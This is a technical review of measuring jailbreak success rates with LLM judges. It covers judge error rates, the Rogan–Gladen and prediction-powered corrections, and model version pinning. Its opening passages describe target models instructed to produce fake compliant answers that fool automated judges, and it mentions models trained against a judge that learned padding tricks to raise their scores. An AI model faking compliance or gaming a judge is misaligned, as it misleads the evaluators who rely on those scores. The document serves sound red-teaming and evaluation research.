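It is unclear how much this inflates ordinary results. The experiments offered the models deception as an option or ordered them to use it, so they provide little evidence of how often the models would deceive unprompted. The evidence from real red-teaming is mostly anecdotal. Panfilov and colleagues cite reports from OpenAI and Anthropic of responses that seemed to go along with a jailbreak but stayed within policy, which caused errors in automatic scoring.

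Access to the target's internals helps detect fake answers. The team trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, on pairs of honest and dishonest statements. On three models with about 32 billion parameters, it flagged over 99% of the fake answers and under 5% of answers to ordinary questions. A probe that only recognised harmful subjects could have produced the same result, so the team also tested theirs on maths problems reworded with harmful themes, where they could check the answers. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96% for QwQ-32B and 73% for Qwen3-32B, but below 15% for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. GPT-5 did about as well as the probe when given the models' written reasoning.

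The probe also showed how fake answers can derail an automated attack. The researchers instructed Qwen3-32B to fake its answers and ran a search attack against it on 50 requests. The HarmBench classifier soon scored the responses as harmful, but the probe marked 96% of those as fake. Outside researchers can't run such a probe on a closed model without the provider's cooperation.

### Countermeasures and their limits

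If an attack uses a judge's scores to guide its search, a different judge should score the final result. HarmBench supplies one classifier for the search and another for scoring, and forbids attackers to optimise against the scoring classifier. Mazeika and colleagues note that several earlier attacks had used the same judge for both. Their two classifiers have different base models, but the search classifier was trained on half of the scoring classifier's training examples. On the roughly 600 labelled responses, the search classifier made 51 errors and the scoring classifier made 41. They shared 26 of these errors, compared with the three or four expected if their errors were independent.

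The team considers this overlap too small to invalidate the final score. That seems optimistic, because the scoring classifier repeated about half of the search classifier's errors. The search classifier's published agreement of 88.6% implies about 68 errors instead of 51, but the overlap would still be far above chance. A scoring judge with a different base model and separate training labels should share fewer errors.

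Research in an area other than red-teaming suggests that a separate judge helps but does not solve the problem. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a small Qwen judge learned to raise their scores with padding and repetition. These tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in training. When the researchers added a reward based on length to stop the padding, the models learned other tricks.

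Some tasks allow a much stricter final check. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent writes attacks to make a target reveal a secret word. During the search, the agent sees scores from a lenient judge that accepts anything resembling a leak. The final evaluator runs the attacks on a different target, is given the word and uses a fixed rule to search for it, and checks that the transcripts are genuine. This approach suits only attacks with an exact, checkable result, and most harmful requests don't have one.

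Coin Flip recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. This makes it more likely that at least one is a real success, but it doesn't show which one. A stricter rule would count a request as a success only after two or three of its responses are flagged. The table shows how many requests would be wrongly counted as successes if each received 100 harmless responses, for two judges with the same average FPR of 0.5%.

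| Flags required | Errors equally likely on every request | Errors confined to a tenth of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 9% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 8.8% |

The stricter rule of requiring at least two successes per request works well against scattered errors but barely helps with clustered ones. It also discards real successes. If a target complies on average once in 100 responses to each request, a perfect judge scoring 100 responses per request would find at least one success on 63% of requests, but at least two on only 26%.

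Human review deals with both kinds of false positive, and the workload is manageable because each request needs only one confirmed response. Reviewers have to read past the opening, though. In two of the 80 responses in Gao's audit, an opening refusal misled one of the annotators as well as the judges. Technical answers need a reviewer who can recognise fake content. Reviewers see only the responses the judge flagged, so the confirmed total is a minimum.

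To look for missed harm, researchers can add harmless framing to responses that people have labelled harmful, and count how many verdicts change. Gao recommends reporting this figure with every ASR. It isn't a miss rate, which also depends on how often the target's real responses contain such framing. Researchers can run the reverse test with answers that an expert knows to be fake. If a judge does badly on either test, combining it with others may help. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's best panel had three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases. It was much steadier than most single judges, though apologies still swayed it.

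## Correcting the rate and stating its uncertainty

The expected ASR is FPR + J × true rate, so researchers who know the judge's error rates can work backwards from the ASR to the true rate. They subtract the FPR and divide by J:

**True rate = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)**

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For target A it gives (0.30 − 0.12) / 0.73, or 24.7%. The subtraction removes the 12 points that false positives would produce even if A had refused everything. Dividing by 0.73 is necessary because each point of true success adds only 0.73 points to the ASR.

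If the same 30% came from target B, where the judge's FPR is 0.22, the true rate would be 0.08 / 0.63, or 12.7%. Using A's error rates for B would give 24.7% again, nearly twice the correct figure, and the error would not be visible in the calculation.

The error rates must also describe the same unit as the ASR. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for transaction agents, warns against correcting a rate counted per turn of conversation with a recall measured per pattern of failure. The equivalent mistake in red-teaming is to correct a best-of-many ASR with error rates for single responses. With five attempts per request, the judge's false positives would give A an ASR of about 47% even if it refused everything, and the formula would raise this to 48%. The calibration set for such a study should consist of whole requests, each with all five responses.

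### Three sources of error

The 24.7% depends on three measurements: the ASR from 500 responses, the FPR from 100 harmless labels and the TPR from 100 harmful ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine their errors by asking how far the corrected rate moves when each measurement moves by one point. In the example, one more point of ASR raises it by 1.37 points, one more point of FPR lowers it by 1.03, and one more point of TPR lowers it by 0.34. Squaring these effects, multiplying each by the variance of its measurement and adding them up gives:

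**Variance = [ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − r)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + r² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J²**

Here r is the corrected rate, n is the number of judged responses, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful labels.

| Source of error | Sample | Term in the brackets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 500 responses | 0.00042 | 38% |
| FPR | 100 harmless labels | 0.00060 | 55% |
| TPR | 100 harmful labels | 0.00008 | 7% |

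The terms add up to 0.00110. Dividing by 0.73² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 24.7% plus or minus 8.9 points, or about 16% to 34%. The uncorrected interval, about 26% to 34%, is less than half as wide because it includes only the first source of error, and it is centred on the biased, uncorrected rate. Lee and colleagues recommend a version with small adjustments for limited samples, which gives about 15% to 33% here.

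Testing more requests, even an unlimited number, would reduce the margin from 8.9 points to no less than 7, because it would not make the estimates of the error rates more precise. Labelling a hundred more harmless responses would reduce it to 7.6. Lee and colleagues also suggest labelling a small pilot sample, perhaps ten responses of each type, and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels. Their rule would give A about 135 harmless and 65 harmful labels, for a margin of 8.4 points from the same total of 200.

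The formula assumes that responses are independent. A study that collects several responses to each request can instead use a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and recalculates the result each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to a judge that compared points made by different reviewers of the same scientific paper. Its bootstrap redraws whole papers, because pairs of points from one paper are related, and also redraws the judge's error rates each time. A red-teaming study would redraw whole requests.

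*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three sources of error to test whether a failure rate is below a set limit. Suppose a company will release A only if its true rate is below 30%, and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly releasing it. A true rate of exactly 30% gives an expected ASR of 33.9%, but after allowing for the three errors, the ASR would have to be below about 28.5% for A to pass. A's ASR of 30% is too high, even though its corrected rate is 24.7%.

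### Weak judges and estimates below zero

Dividing by J magnifies any measurement error, so the variance grows as 1/J². The figures in the table are for a true rate of 25%, 500 judged responses and 100 labels of each type.

| TPR | FPR | J | Margin on the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | ±6 points |
| 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.73 | ±9 points |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | ±16 points |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 | ±29 points |
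| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | ±89 points |

A corrected rate can therefore be further from the truth than the raw ASR, as Greiner showed for disease surveys in 2003. With the invented judge and these sample sizes, the raw ASR is typically closer when the true rate is between about 30% and 60%, because the judge's false positives and false negatives largely cancel in that range. Knowing this range is little help in practice because the researchers don't know the true rate, and the raw interval doesn't account for the judge's errors.

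*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead estimates the true rate and the error rates together by maximum likelihood, under limits on how bad the judge can be. These limits narrow the interval, but they have to come from real knowledge of the judge.

The correction can also give impossible results. If A's ASR had been 9%, the corrected rate would be −4%. This could easily happen by chance, because the FPR of 12% is an estimate from 100 labels and the real figure may be 8% or 9%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets such results to zero. That is reasonable for a single target if the report also gives the interval, here zero to about 6%. An average over many targets should keep the negative values, because setting them to zero removes errors in only one direction.

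If the ASR were 2% instead, the corrected rate would be −14%, about three standard errors below zero, which is strong evidence that the FPR measured on the labelled responses doesn't apply to this target. The researchers should then discard the correction and label some of the target's own responses. *Catching One in Five* describes a batch in which the judge flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The corrected rate was zero or less, and no adjustment to the judge's total could have recovered those defects.

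### Multiplying by precision

Gao recommends a simpler adjustment: multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. The researchers checked 200 of A's original 500 responses, including 100 that the judge had flagged. Of those 100, 70 were harmful, so the precision was 0.70. Multiplying 30% by 0.70 gives 21%, the share of all responses that were both flagged and harmful.

That correction removes the false positives but leaves out the harmful responses the judge missed. In the same check, 5 of the 100 unflagged responses were harmful. Unflagged responses made up 70% of the study, so the missed harmful responses add 3.5 percentage points (5% of 70%), for a total of 24.5%. Someone who labels only flagged responses can't calculate this addition, so their adjusted rate is a minimum.

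The effect of this adjustment depends on the judge. Of Gao's 596 responses, 45% were harmful. The adjustment would lower the HarmBench classifier's rate from 53% to 44%, but it would change Qwen2.5-7B's 8% only slightly, because nearly all of that judge's errors were harmful responses it missed. Gao points out that the adjustment doesn't fix low recall. The adjusted attack success rates in *A Coin Flip for Safety* don't correct for it either.

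The precision also has to be measured on a sample with the same mix of harmful and harmless responses as the study. For a target with a true rate of 5%, the expected ASR is about 16%. Multiplying that by the 88% precision from the half-harmful calibration set would still give about 14%.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating the TPR and FPR. The researchers let the judge score every response, have people label a random sample from the same target, and use the sample to measure how far the judge's total is off:

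**PPI estimate = ASR − (share the judge flagged in the sample − share people labelled harmful in the sample)**

Suppose the researchers draw 200 further responses from A at random. The judge flags 66 of them (33%), and people label 54 harmful (27%). The judge's rate is 6 percentage points too high in the sample, so the estimate for A is 30% minus 6 points, or 24%.

The sample contains a second clue. The judge flagged 33% of it but only 30% of the main study, which suggests that the sample happens to contain slightly more harmful responses than usual. PPI takes this difference at face value and moves the human figure of 27% down by the full 3 points. But some of the difference may be noise in the judge's verdicts. An improved method called PPI++ moves the human figure by only a fraction λ (lambda) of it:

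**PPI++ estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (ASR − judge's share in the sample)**

*PPI++* (2023) explains that the estimate uses only the human-labelled sample when λ = 0 and is ordinary PPI when λ = 1. The method chooses λ to minimise the variance. For target A the best value is about 0.46, so the estimate is 27% minus 1.4 points, or 25.6%. If the judge's scores carry no information, the best value is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction is undefined in that case because it would divide by zero.

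The methods need very different numbers of labels. The table shows how many randomly chosen responses people would have to label to estimate A's true rate to within 6 points. These numbers are calculated from the variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

| Method | Labels needed with 500 judged responses | Labels needed with unlimited judged responses |
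|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 200 | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1,400 | 220 |
| PPI | 240 | 135 |
| PPI++ | 125 | 105 |

With 500 judged responses, the Rogan–Gladen correction would need more labels than there are responses. Having people label all 500 would give a margin of error of less than 4 points without any judge. Ordinary PPI also does slightly worse than human labels alone, because the judge's verdicts add more noise than information. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gives the general condition under which PPI does worse, which depends on how much the verdicts vary compared with how closely they follow the labels.

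PPI++ does best in both columns, but it never halves the number of human labels needed. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no such method can save more than half of the human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. The paper found even smaller savings in practice. The saving also shrinks on safer targets. If A's true rate were 5%, 200 human labels plus unlimited verdicts from the invented judge would give an estimate only about as precise as 250 human labels alone.

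The guarantee that PPI++ is never worse than using human labels alone holds only for large samples, because researchers have to estimate λ from the data. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that for normally distributed data, PPI++ does at least as well as human labels alone only if the correlation between the judge's scores and the labels is at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. That threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.07 for 200. Yes-or-no verdicts aren't normally distributed, so these figures are only a guide, but the invented judge's correlation of about 0.69 is well above both.

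### When the labelled responses have a different mix

PPI requires a random sample, or weights that correct for how the researchers chose the sample. The original calibration set for A, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses, isn't random. The judge flagged 48.5% of it and people labelled 50% harmful, so PPI would add the 1.5-point difference to the judge's 30%, giving 31.5%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 24.7% from the same labels, because it uses the judge's error rates on harmful and harmless responses separately.

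Lee and colleagues tested this advantage in a simulation. They kept the true share in the main study at 50% and varied the share in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed correct on average throughout, while PPI and a correction based on precision were biased whenever the shares differed. The simulation held the judge's error rates constant, so it shows only that the correction still works when harm becomes more or less common. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences in response length or style could change the error rates, and suggest correcting short and long responses separately.

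They also tried the correction on Chatbot Arena votes for six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Across 100 random splits of the data, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. The intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Chen and colleagues found Rogan–Gladen less favourable when they compared which methods give the shortest valid intervals from a random sample of labels. They proved that it has a higher variance than PPI in large samples unless the judge is perfect, and that no method outperforms PPI++ with the best λ when verdicts are yes-or-no. In simulations with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

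Their test on real data used votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with 10% of the votes as labels. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had J values of only 0.14 to 0.46. Over 1,000 random splits, the average 90% interval was 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 for PPI and 27 to 30 for PPI++. But the ordinary formula would give intervals of about 23 to 26 points from the labelled votes alone, even though each sample contained only 41 to 49 of them. With judges this weak and so few labels, the judges seem to have added no precision.

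The two papers recommend different methods because they assume the labels come from different sources. PPI++ makes better use of randomly sampled labels from the target itself. The Rogan–Gladen correction can use labels from another target, if the judge's error rates are the same on both. These advantages cannot be combined. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) showed that adapting PPI++ to use another model's labels forces λ to equal 1/J, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan–Gladen correction.

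### Fiedler's test of shared calibration

Fiedler studied what happens when researchers compare two models using error rates measured on only one of them. If the error rates really are the same, the FPR cancels out and the true difference is the difference in ASR divided by J. The safeguard that cut A's expected ASR from 33.9% to 26.6%, for instance, cut its true rate by 7.3 / 0.73, or 10 points. If the error rates differ, using A's rates for B gives an average error of:

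**[true rate of B × (TPR of B − TPR of A) + (1 − true rate of B) × (FPR of B − FPR of A)] / J of A**

Any mismatch is therefore divided by J as well. Fiedler simulated two models with a true gap of 5 points. He first varied the judge's J while keeping the difference in J between the models at 0.05. The intervals from shared calibration contained the true gap too rarely even at moderate J, and did worse as J fell. He then fixed J at 0.3 for one model and gradually raised it for the other. By the time the difference reached 0.3, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores. Correcting each model separately with Rogan–Gladen avoided most of the bias but gave wide intervals, while PPI++ with labels from both models stayed close to the intended 95% coverage.

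The real data came from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions in four subjects. The judges saw each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. The true labels came from the answer key, and a random third of the questions was used for calibration.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | Difference (95% interval) |
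|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |
| Law | Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 | −0.04 (−0.15 to 0.07) |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | 0.39 | 0.49 | −0.09 (−0.21 to 0.03) |
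| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 | −0.10 (−0.25 to 0.04) |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | 0.37 | 0.43 | −0.06 (−0.18 to 0.05) |

In the biology comparison, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but both judges scored Gemma lower, and the shared correction increased the error. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
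|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels, same total | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

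The cause is that Mistral's error rates differed between the models it judged. It accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Overall, it accepted 69.9% of Gemma's answers. Correcting that figure with the rates measured on Qwen's answers (a TPR of 0.988 and an FPR of 0.605) gives about 25%, but Gemma's true accuracy was 77%. Some of Mistral's apparent errors may reflect a mismatch in criteria, because it assessed the reasoning while the answer key covered only the final letter. If a judge rejected a right letter because the reasoning behind it was poor, that would count as an error.

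PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, and three of its four intervals did not contain the true value. With a judge this weak, PPI++ relies mainly on the labelled third of the questions, and Gemma may have done unusually well on that third.

The difference in J was a clear warning sign in biology but not in maths, where its intervals included zero. The two models' accuracy in maths differed by only 0.3 points, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ estimated the gap at under a point. In law, Mistral's raw scores overstated both models' accuracy by about 39 points, so the errors cancelled and the estimated gap was almost exactly right.

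Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J, both with intervals, as warning signs rather than as a test that a study can pass. The difference in J can be zero even when the error rates are far apart, as with the two equally safe systems in Chouldechova and colleagues' example. There, correcting the expected ASR of the system with the higher FPR using the other system's error rates would give 73% when the true rate is 50%.

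This evidence concerns graded exam answers, not attacks. Most of the red-teaming judges in the earlier examples had a J of at least 0.6, so errors as large as those in biology may be uncommon. But two of the prompted judges in Gao's test had a J below 0.2, and the same arithmetic applies whatever the judge is grading. Feng and colleagues ran experiments closer to red-teaming, on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of a chatbot's answers. They too found that correcting a judge's total beats using the human labels alone only when the judge is good enough, and that PPI methods usually do better than a correction based on the TPR and FPR.

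### Correct, label more or report the human sample

Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a better estimate than using the same number of labels to measure the rate directly on a random sample. If the judge is equally good at recognising harmful and harmless responses, and has scored an unlimited number of them, J must be at least 0.71 at a true rate of 50%, 0.76 at 25% and 0.92 at 5%. The correction therefore needs a very accurate judge when the target is well defended, because the true rate is then low. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

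Combined with the results on PPI++, this suggests the following procedure:

1. If people have labelled a random or properly weighted sample of the target's own responses, estimate the true rate from those labels first. If the margin is small enough for the claim, report that estimate, with the ASR beside it.
2. If the margin is too wide, add the judge's verdicts with PPI++, provided that there are at least a hundred or so labels and the interval for J is well above zero. With fewer labels or a weaker judge, stay with the human sample.
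3. If the labels come from another target, or the researchers chose them to balance harmful and harmless responses, use the Rogan–Gladen correction. For another target's labels, first check that the TPR and the FPR each carry over. Report the full interval.
4. If the interval is still too wide, find the largest of the three error terms and collect more of whatever would reduce it. If J is close to zero or the estimate is far below zero, more requests won't help, and the effort should go into a random human-labelled sample or a better judge.

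The threshold of a hundred labels is a matter of judgement. A study that can do none of this should describe its ASR as the share of requests the judge flagged and make no claim about the true rate.

The researchers testing A could have reported a narrower interval than 16% to 34%. They read responses in random order until they had 100 harmful ones, then kept only 100 of the harmless ones. At a true rate of about 25%, they would have read roughly 400 responses, 300 or so of them harmless. If they had recorded every label, the human sample alone would have given a margin of about 4.2 points, less than half the corrected ASR's margin. Adding the judge's 500 verdicts with PPI++ would have reduced it to about 3.6 points.

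## Fixing and recording model versions

The researchers testing target A had the judge score 500 responses, then measured its error rates on a different set. Their corrected rate of 24.7% is right only if the same version of A produced both sets and the same version of the judge scored them. When both models run on a provider's servers, an unchanged model name does not guarantee that the versions stayed the same.

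### What can change behind one name

A commercial model is usually a language model combined with other software, and the provider can change any part of the system. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, use the term "versioning problem" for the resulting uncertainty about what a study tested.

| What changes | Possible effect on the target | Possible effect on the judge |
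|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | It complies with different requests | Its TPR and FPR both shift |
| Hidden system prompt | It refuses more or less often | It reads the study's criterion more strictly or loosely |
| Safety filters | The system blocks an answer that the model would have given | The system blocks the harmful text it should score, so there is no verdict |
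| Routing | A different model answers some requests | A model with unknown error rates scores some responses |
| Numerical precision and hardware | A rounding difference changes one word, and then the rest of the answer | Borderline verdicts flip |
| Reasoning effort (how much working a model writes before it answers) | It becomes better or worse at recognising a disguised request | It becomes better or worse at following a long response |
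| Default settings, such as temperature and length limit | Answers vary more, or stop before the harmful part | The output stops before the verdict |

Changing either the target or the judge during a study can shift the ASR, but only a change of target can alter the true success rate. Suppose the provider replaces A after 250 of the 500 requests, and the new version has a true success rate of 15% instead of 25%. The expected ASR is 30% for the first half, 23% for the second and about 27% overall, which matches neither version's rate. If instead A stays the same but the judge changes halfway and its FPR rises from 0.12 to 0.22, the expected ASR rises from 30% to 38%, although A is no less safe than before.

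If the judge changed partway through and the researchers saved the responses, they can score all 500 again with a single version of the judge. If the target changed, they can't send the remaining 250 requests to the old version because it no longer exists, so they have to report the two halves separately or start again.

It is therefore safer to collect all the responses first and then score them together in random order. If the judge changes during scoring, the change will affect every target about equally. An attack that uses a judge's scores to guide its search needs verdicts while it runs, but the final scoring can still happen after all the responses are collected.

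### What an alias and a snapshot promise

The usual precaution is pinning, which means calling a named snapshot instead of an alias. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine poor coding practices, including failing to pin the model version and leaving the temperature or reasoning effort unset. The paper's detection tool found at least one of the nine in 73.5% of 692 open-source projects, but this figure doesn't show how many projects failed to pin.

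A model name can be hard to identify as an alias or a snapshot. OpenAI's "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07" is a dated snapshot, and "gpt-5-mini" is the general alias. But a user's list of OpenAI models in *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on the company's developer forum, gives "gpt-5.6" as an alias for "gpt-5.6-sol", which has no date either. An August 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" under model snapshots, although "latest" suggests an alias.

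Anthropic's model names work differently. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports that the undated identifier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is itself the fixed version, and that no dated form exists. It quotes the company's 2026 documentation: "Anthropic does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". Anthropic may still change the software that routes requests, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, and it describes the effects as "minor differences".

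The same model can also have a different status on another company's platform. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, a September 2026 study of repeated verdicts, Ayyagari called Gemini and Claude models, including Sonnet 4.6, through Google's cloud platform, using names that Ayyagari describes as aliases. The model version that the platform returned with its responses stayed the same for each judge throughout the main experiment. A constant version string is useful evidence that the provider did not switch to a newer release, but Ayyagari points out that a provider can change how it serves a model without changing the string.

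Access can also depend on the account. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* announced two access tiers for approved security researchers, with the model names "daybreak-blue-latest" and "daybreak-red-latest". A red team with special access may therefore be testing a different system from the one ordinary customers use.

Michaelov and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they knew of no provider that let users choose an exact version, committed to keeping old versions available and gave trustworthy assurances of both. Anthropic's statement about its identifiers partly meets the first condition, but users have to trust the company that it is true.

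### How long a version lasts

Pinning a model snapshot works only until the provider withdraws it. As of autumn 2026, OpenAI classes each model as active, deprecated or shut down. Customers can use a deprecated model until its shutdown date, and OpenAI says it always notifies affected customers by email and in its documentation.

Users have recently been given three to six months' notice. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove several image models on December 1. An earlier copy of OpenAI's *Deprecations* records an April 22 notice about older GPT snapshots. A customer email reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, apparently about the same withdrawal, lists several dated snapshots for shutdown on July 23. According to *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a blog's summary of the company's rules, the minimum notice is three months for specialised variants and can be as little as two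 weeks for preview models, and safety concerns can shorten either.

The snapshot "gpt-4o-search-preview-2025-03-11" was on the July list, so it lasted about 16 months from the date in its name. "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07" is due to shut down on December 10, 2026, also after 16 months. If researchers test a target six months into a 16-month period and publish six months later, others have about four months to repeat the work.

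Shutdown notices are not always clear about what they cover. In *Clarification needed*, a developer who used the GPT-5 mini snapshot asked whether the alias would keep working after the December shutdown. The answer matters less for a red-teaming study than for a product, because an alias that kept working would have to point to a different model version.

Retirement also affects judges that researchers have trained themselves. OpenAI will let customers run fine-tuned models until it deprecates the underlying base model, but existing customers can't start new training jobs after January 6, 2027, so they won't be able to train a replacement judge there after that date.

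Google's platform withdrew an older Gemini Pro snapshot during Ayyagari's study, which ended a planned comparison between versions. Before starting, researchers should look up the retirement dates of both the target and the judge and save a copy of the documentation, which can change. Between August and autumn 2026, OpenAI changed its recommended replacement for one of the image models it was retiring but left the notice and shutdown dates unchanged.

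### Repeated verdicts from a pinned judge

Ayyagari tested whether a judge gives the same verdict twice when its version is fixed and its temperature is zero. Four judges compared answers from ten models with fixed reference answers, using 500 requests from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2, both public sets of ordinary requests. Each judge repeated these comparisons ten times on identical text, except that Sonnet 4.6 did not finish AlpacaEval. The flip rate is the chance that two runs give different verdicts on the same comparison.

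| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Pairs of runs with a different top three, Arena-Hard | Pairs of runs with a different top five, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0% | 36–56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 51–62% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 0% | 53% |

(The ranges depend on how one breaks exact ties.)

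The overall rankings were mostly stable. Each judge put the same model first in every run, and no model switched between beating the reference answers and losing to them. Only models with similar scores changed places. Haiku's top five often changed, despite its very low flip rate, because two models were almost tied for fifth place.

On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of comparisons. In the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, probably because the comparisons were close.

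Ayyagari did not test what caused the flips, but lists some likely causes from earlier research. Computers round as they add, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order can vary with the number of requests a server processes together. Differences between machines can have a similar effect. If the provider reused some stored verdicts for identical requests, the true flip rates would be higher than the measured ones. Ayyagari did not prevent this, so some of Haiku's stability may have come from stored verdicts.

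In a red-teaming study, random flips would have little effect on the ASR. If a share f of the verdicts differs between two scorings of the same n responses, and the flips are independent, the standard deviation of the difference between the two ASRs is:

**√(f / n)**

With a flip rate of 5%, about 25 of A's 500 verdicts would change, but most of the changes would cancel out. The difference between the two ASRs would have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so they would usually be within 2 points of each other. With a flip rate of 10%, they would usually be within 3 points. The ordinary margin of error on the ASR, about 4 points here, already includes this randomness if the judge scores each response once. Verdict changes don't cancel out when the judge shifts many of them in the same direction, as in the earlier example of a judge whose FPR rises to 0.22.

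Flips matter more for claims about individual responses. If a judge flags a borderline response half the time, scoring it five times and counting any flag as a success would produce a success 97% of the time. Researchers who repeat verdicts should decide in advance how to combine them, and can send responses with split verdicts to human labellers.

Ayyagari's flip rates may not carry over to red-teaming, because the judges compared two ordinary answers instead of deciding whether one response was harmful, and they all ran on one company's platform. Flip rates also seem to depend heavily on the material. In a pilot study, Haiku compared two Gemini models on 80 of the Arena-Hard prompts and flipped 2.9% of the time, more than 20 times its rate in the main experiment. The pilot also used a different verdict format, so the material may not be the whole explanation. Plain refusals would probably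 produce few flips, and half-refusals many more. Researchers could roughly estimate the flip rate in their own red-teaming study by scoring a hundred of its responses several times.

Pinning the judge's version is still worthwhile. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 ranked about 5 of the 45 pairs of models in the opposite order, while two runs of the same version differed on only about 2 pairs. That comparison is rough, because a length limit cut off about 13% of the answers and the two versions may have judged those answers differently.

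### Sonnet 4.6 in June and August

Flips between runs are random noise around a fixed version. More worryingly, Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its behaviour between June and August 2026 under an identifier that Anthropic documents as fixed. The study asks models about moral dilemmas, and this comparison covers 768 trials from those two months with matching questions and settings. Huang sent them through the same client program, and the text that the program added differed only in date and version stamps.

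With reasoning effort set to low, the model's written reasoning fell from 279 characters in June to none in August. The model also began to refuse two dilemmas about veterinary treatment. On the questions without reasoning, its tendency to favour an answer because of its position roughly halved, though this is an imprecise estimate based on only 11 groups of questions. A related bias, towards one answer when the question changed from "approve" to "oppose", stayed the same to three decimal places.

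Huang also reports that the model used reasoning on 59% of runs at low effort in June and on 100% in a later configuration at maximum effort, which Huang used to get the reasoning back. Because the effort setting differed, these figures don't show an increase under fixed conditions. When effort was kept low, reasoning decreased.

Huang suspects that Anthropic changed its serving software, not the weights. This fits the company's description of what it may alter, and a new safety classifier could explain the refusals. But the evidence does not establish the cause, because only Anthropic can see how it handled each request and the client program's version stamp had also changed. It is also debatable whether Anthropic's promise not to change the "configuration" covers the amount of reasoning at a given setting.

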